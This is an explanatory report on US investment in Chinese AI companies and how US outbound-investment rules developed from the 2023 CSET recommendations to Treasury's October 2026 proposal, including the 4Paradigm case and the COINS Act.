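Chinese investors still dominate the funding of Chinese AI. American venture investors began pulling back well before August 2023, when President Biden signed the order restricting their investment in China. US venture investment in China across all sectors fell from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, according to figures from the research firm Rhodium Group cited by The China Project.

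More recent PitchBook data on AI covers all foreign investors, not just Americans. Tng and George found that deals with at least one foreign investor peaked at 9 to 10 percent of the value of Chinese AI venture deals between 2018 and 2021. The share fell to 3.7 percent in 2023 and rose to 7.1 percent in 2025. Foreign investors took part in fewer than 3 percent of deals in recent years.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the 37 percent in the 2023 study to measure how far American investment fell. Even at its peak, PitchBook's share for all foreigners was far below CSET's share for Americans alone. PitchBook lists about 6,000 deals worth $85 billion for 2016 to 2021, while Weinstein and Luong had 2,299 deals worth $110 billion for a period one year longer. Their data evidently leave out many small deals. English-language databases may be more likely to record a deal if an American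 took part, so the true American share of deals was probably below 17 percent. But missing small deals can't explain the gap in value. The two sources may treat the Chinese offices of American firms differently, or include different types of deals.

The foreign share of deal value jumped to 21.6 percent in 2026, as of April 12, but foreigners took part in only about eight of 286 deals (2.9 percent). Those deals were worth roughly $2 billion in total, including money from Chinese investors in the same rounds.

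The recent boom supports Weinstein's view that Chinese companies can find money without Americans. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) puts funding for the sector at more than 300 billion RMB ($44.7 billion) in the first six months of 2026. Chinese AI startups still have access to only about a tenth as much money as American ones, according to Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*. The money also goes increasingly to established companies. According to PitchBook, the value of early-stage AI deals fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025. American investors in the 2023 study mostly backed young companies, which may therefore have more trouble replacing American money than the overall total suggests.

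Some American money may be returning by routes that startup deal records don't cover. A December 2025 press report reproduced in Low (2025) describes investors buying shares in listed Chinese technology companies and in funds that track the sector. It also describes China-based venture firms raising new US dollar funds, and American university endowments considering a return.

China has also begun to block deals. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to reverse its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, according to RSIS's *China Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*. Manus is headquartered in Singapore, so under CSET's rule the purchase would count as American investment in Southeast Asia rather than China.

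## Luong's policy proposals and the rules the United States adopted

In their February 2023 study, Weinstein and Luong recommended that the US government set clear objectives for any investment restrictions, run a pilot program to collect data on American investments, widen an existing list of Chinese military-industrial companies, and bar Americans from investing in companies on the Entity List.

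Both lists had gaps. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the companies it names, but it doesn't stop Americans from buying shares in them. Treasury's list of military-industrial companies does restrict investment, but the Investment Company Institute (2025), a trade group for investment funds, points out that it deals with publicly traded securities. That leaves out the private startups that venture investors mostly back. The pilot program would have helped fill a gap in the study's data, since Crunchbase rarely shows how much each investor in a round paid.

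President Biden signed an executive order on August 9, 2023, requiring Treasury to write rules for investment in advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. It applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Americans would have to notify Treasury of some deals and stay out of others. Treasury did not plan to review deals one by one, so investors would have to work out for themselves which deals the rules covered. Much of Luong's later argument is about how hard that would be.

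### "Exclusively used" and the 4Paradigm contract

Treasury set out its first ideas that month in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). It considered banning investment in Chinese companies that develop AI software designed to be "exclusively used" for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. Investors would have to report deals with companies whose AI was exclusively for certain other uses, such as facial recognition or controlling robots. Treasury did not want to cover companies that make AI only for consumers and other civilian users.

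Luong and Weinstein replied to Treasury's plan in September 2023, together with Sarah Bauerle Danzman of Indiana University and the Atlantic Council, and Tim Fist and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). All five wrote in a personal capacity. In Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues (2023), *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*, they broadly supported the plan but asked Treasury to replace the "exclusively used" standard with one that matched export controls. The new standard would cover AI "intended, entirely or in part," for the same military, intelligence or surveillance uses.

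Luong testified to the USCC on February 1, 2024, that most AI systems are flexible enough for customers to adapt to their own needs. 4Paradigm's 2020 contract with the Chinese military, for instance, included software that classifies and searches data. A ban on "exclusively" military AI could fail to cover the company because it also has civilian customers.

Treasury's suggested alternative, "primarily used," would not have solved the problem. A company might earn 95 percent of its revenue from retailers and 5 percent from the army by selling both the same planning software. That software would be neither exclusively nor primarily used by the military. Under the comment's wording, the ban would apply if the company intended to sell to the army.

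One contract can show that the gap exists but not how many companies fall into it. CSET had reportedly found only one US-funded Chinese company developing AI for military or public safety use, which is some evidence that Treasury's original wording would have stopped very few deals.

According to *Industry Responses to the U.S. Outbound Investment Regulatory Regime*, many companies and trade groups wanted to keep the narrow wording, preferring "exclusively" to "primarily" because it left less room for confusion. The Advanced Medical Technology Association worried that the separate reporting requirement could cover commercial medical products with no military application. The comment's wording could create similar doubts about, for example, diagnostic software that a company also hopes to sell to military hospitals.

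A company's intentions can also change after someone invests in it. Someone who bought shares in 4Paradigm in 2018 could not have known about a contract signed in 2020. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues asked what protection investors would have if a company later changed its business. Treasury's draft partly answered this question by making investors responsible for what they knew or could reasonably have found out.

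### Naming companies

Luong also recommended an entity-based approach, in which the government would list the companies that Americans may not invest in. She argued that the danger of an AI system depends partly on who develops or uses it, and that with a list, officials would not have to decide which systems are military.

A list would also make compliance easier and fairer. Under an end-use test, an American firm that investigated a Chinese startup thoroughly might find a military connection and decline to invest, and a less careful American competitor would get the deal. If the startup were on a list, neither firm could invest.

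The main objection is that lists lag behind events. For example, the Commerce Department added 4Paradigm to the Entity List in March 2023, about three years after the military contract. The lag matters a great deal for venture capital because young companies have had little time to attract official attention.

A company can also get around a list by moving its work to a new business with a different name. Officials can extend a ban to subsidiaries, but a separate company that hires the same engineers is harder to catch. Some of the deals that worried Weinstein and Luong would also have stayed legal. GSR Ventures, for example, invested alongside iFlytek rather than in it, so a ban on buying iFlytek's shares would not have applied.

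These are strong objections to relying on a list alone, which Luong did not propose. The 2023 comment combined company restrictions with the broader end-use test and a separate rule for frontier AI models, so that one measure might cover cases that another missed. But the combination loses much of the promised simplicity. The list would mainly settle cases that officials already knew about. Investors would still have to investigate every unlisted company, and two firms could still disagree about the same one.

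### The rule in force since January 2025

The US Treasury published a formal proposal in mid-2024 and the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, that October. The rule carries out the 2023 executive order and took effect on January 2, 2025. It bans investment in a Chinese company that develops an AI system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use. The intended-use criterion could cover a company like 4Paradigm.

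The rule also uses the amount of computation that went into training a model, whatever the model is for:

- Above 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), investment in the developer is prohibited.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the limit is 10^24.
- Above 10^23 operations, investors must notify Treasury if no ban applies.

An American could therefore invest in the developer of a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations but would have to report the deal. Investors must also report deals with companies whose AI is for certain uses, including cybersecurity and controlling robots.

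Under the US rules, a deal that would normally only require notification is prohibited if the Chinese company is on the Entity List, the military-industrial list or certain other government lists. The ban is narrower than the 2023 recommendation because it applies to a company on the Entity List only if the company also works on one of the covered technologies.

The final rule is close to the September 2023 comment in its treatment of military intent, frontier models and the use of lists, but this is weak evidence that the comment influenced it. Treasury states that the final rule reflects its consideration of public comments, but it received 61 on the first draft alone, according to Morrison Foerster's *Outbound Investment Review Program*. In that draft, Treasury had already asked whether to replace "exclusively used" and whether to use existing lists. The training thresholds may also have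 come from Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used them too. Treasury took its definition of an AI system from that order, according to Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment*.

### The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal

Until late 2025 the program rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues had urged Congress to write the program into law and give the agencies enough money and staff. Congress wrote it into law on December 18, 2025, with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defense bill. The act authorizes $150 million to carry out the program, according to Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule*, but Congress must appropriate that money separately. The law expires after seven years, according to HSF Kramer's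 *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. It leaves the technical details to Treasury, which proposed new rules on October 22, 2026. Comments are due by December 7, 2026, and the final rules by March 13, 2027. The existing rule applies until then.

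The proposal's AI restrictions are far broader than anything in the 2023 comment. It would ban investment in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just machines more capable than people. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) lists agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones among the products covered.

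The end-use tests and computing thresholds would both disappear. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the technology moving too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models. Developers may learn to train an equally capable model with less computation, so this is a good argument against a fixed threshold. It is a weaker argument for banning investment in all AI companies, because Treasury could lower the threshold or return to a test based on military use.

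Wiseman and Tang report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. According to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), that minimum applies only to deals that require notification. If so, a direct investment in a Chinese AI company would be illegal at any size. Americans could still buy exchange-traded shares, as long as they gained no special rights such as a board seat. They could also commit up to $2 million to a fund as limited partners. These exceptions partly fit the 2023 comment's concern about what investors provide besides money, because small shareholders and limited partners usually have less contact with a company's managers.

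Lists would matter more for chips than for AI, since AI companies would face the ban whether or not they were listed. Some chip deals would still only need notification, but the proposal would ban them if the company or one of its affiliates appeared on the Pentagon's 1260H List of Chinese military companies. Treasury does not currently plan to publish a list of all the companies the rules cover.

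A general ban would still provide some of what Luong wanted from a list. Investors would no longer need to agree on whether a Chinese AI startup's software had a military use, only that the company was Chinese and developed AI. But the ban would also cover the consumer companies that Treasury tried to exclude in 2023, probably including online retailers that develop their own recommendation software.

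The government would also lose information if every covered AI deal were prohibited, because investors would have no such deals left to report. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications for chips and AI combined in the program's first 21 months.

The table compares the main proposals with the current rule and the October 2026 proposal.

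| Proposal | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Adopted | Adopted, with broader aims |
| Pilot program to collect data | Overtaken by permanent notification | Overtaken; AI notifications would end |
| Wider military-industrial list | Not adopted; uses the list as it stands | Not adopted |
| Ban on investing in Entity List companies | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
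| Ban covering AI partly for military use | Adopted in different words | Overtaken by the general AI ban |
| Technical test for frontier models | Adopted | Overtaken by the general AI ban |
| Law and funding from Congress | Not adopted when the rule began | Adopted through the COINS Act |
| Coordination with allies | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |

The broader aims are clearest in biotechnology, which Treasury has added to the program. Treasury's reasons include biological weapons and "harm to U.S. supply chain security", as quoted in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). Protecting supply chains is a different goal from keeping American money out of the Chinese military, and officials would need different evidence to judge whether the rules had achieved it.

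These rules do not address one recommendation in Luong's testimony, that policymakers get better assessments of China's technology. She noted that CSET experts had proposed a center outside the intelligence agencies to collect and analyze public information.

### The dispute over breadth

In February 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP argued for restrictions on whole technology sectors as well as on listed companies. It had investigated GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International, and reported that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies, about $1.9 billion of it in AI. Rhodium Group credits the committee with prompting the COINS Act.

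The committee had the firms' own records, so its total is better evidence of what American firms paid than the $40.2 billion in the 2023 study, which includes other investors' money. The case of 4Paradigm also gives the committee's argument some support. If a civilian company can start selling to the military at any time, a rule based on its present business may apply too late. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

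A company's ability to sell to the military does not show that American investment made those sales possible. Business groups have argued that restrictions may shift deals to competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked Treasury to exempt completely passive investments, suggesting a limit of 15 percent, so that American firms would not be at an unfair disadvantage. In its comments on the 2024 proposal, the National Foreign Trade Council (2024) repeated its request for a full study of how far investors from other countries would replace Americans. It noted that Treasury had analyzed the cost of the program, which is a separate question.

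These groups represent companies that would bear the costs, but their question is fair. The 100 notifications are not enough to answer it, because they leave out deals that investors abandoned and do not show whether anyone else supplied the money. In a 2024 *Statement for the Record*, Luong's co-author Bauerle Danzman told the USCC that the United States was the main overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital. American rules therefore affect much of the foreign money in China, though the flows had shrunk before the rules took effect.

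Luong's position was between the two camps. She wanted the ban to cover companies that do both civilian and military business, but she asked Treasury to define the program carefully. She warned that even a narrow order could make American firms reluctant to invest in China at all, and that US restrictions were adding to the pressure on Beijing to become self-sufficient. A general ban on AI investment would make both effects more likely.

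### Allies and Beijing

Luong's third recommendation in 2024 was to work with allies to track venture capital and private equity going into Chinese AI companies. Investors from other countries also back these companies, so they could take over deals that Americans had to give up. By then the Group of Seven had issued a statement on the risks of outbound investment, and Britain and the United States had made a joint declaration. Luong wanted more practical cooperation, such as governments telling one another about worrying deals.

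Cooperation among allies would probably limit expert help to Chinese AI companies more than it would limit their funding. Most deals in the 2023 study had only Chinese investors, and an agreement among allies would not affect those. Without an agreement, experienced European or Japanese investors could still offer some of the advice and contacts that Americans did.

Luong also hoped that cooperation would keep the United States from stretching its jurisdiction too far, but the 2026 proposal would extend it. American executives at foreign companies were already barred from directing prohibited deals. Under the proposal, they would also have to notify Treasury personally of any reportable deal they knowingly direct. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching controls, partly because American executives could otherwise become a liability to their employers.

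The proposal also expands the definition of a Chinese company to include businesses that Chinese people or organizations control by contract, and those that do most of their work in China. Rhodium Group thinks this is a response to Manus, the AI startup that moved to Singapore. Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by the American venture firm Benchmark Capital.

China is developing its own controls on investment abroad and has reportedly planned to require government approval for US investment in its AI companies. If both governments restrict the same deals, it will be harder to tell how much of any further fall in American investment is due to the US rules.
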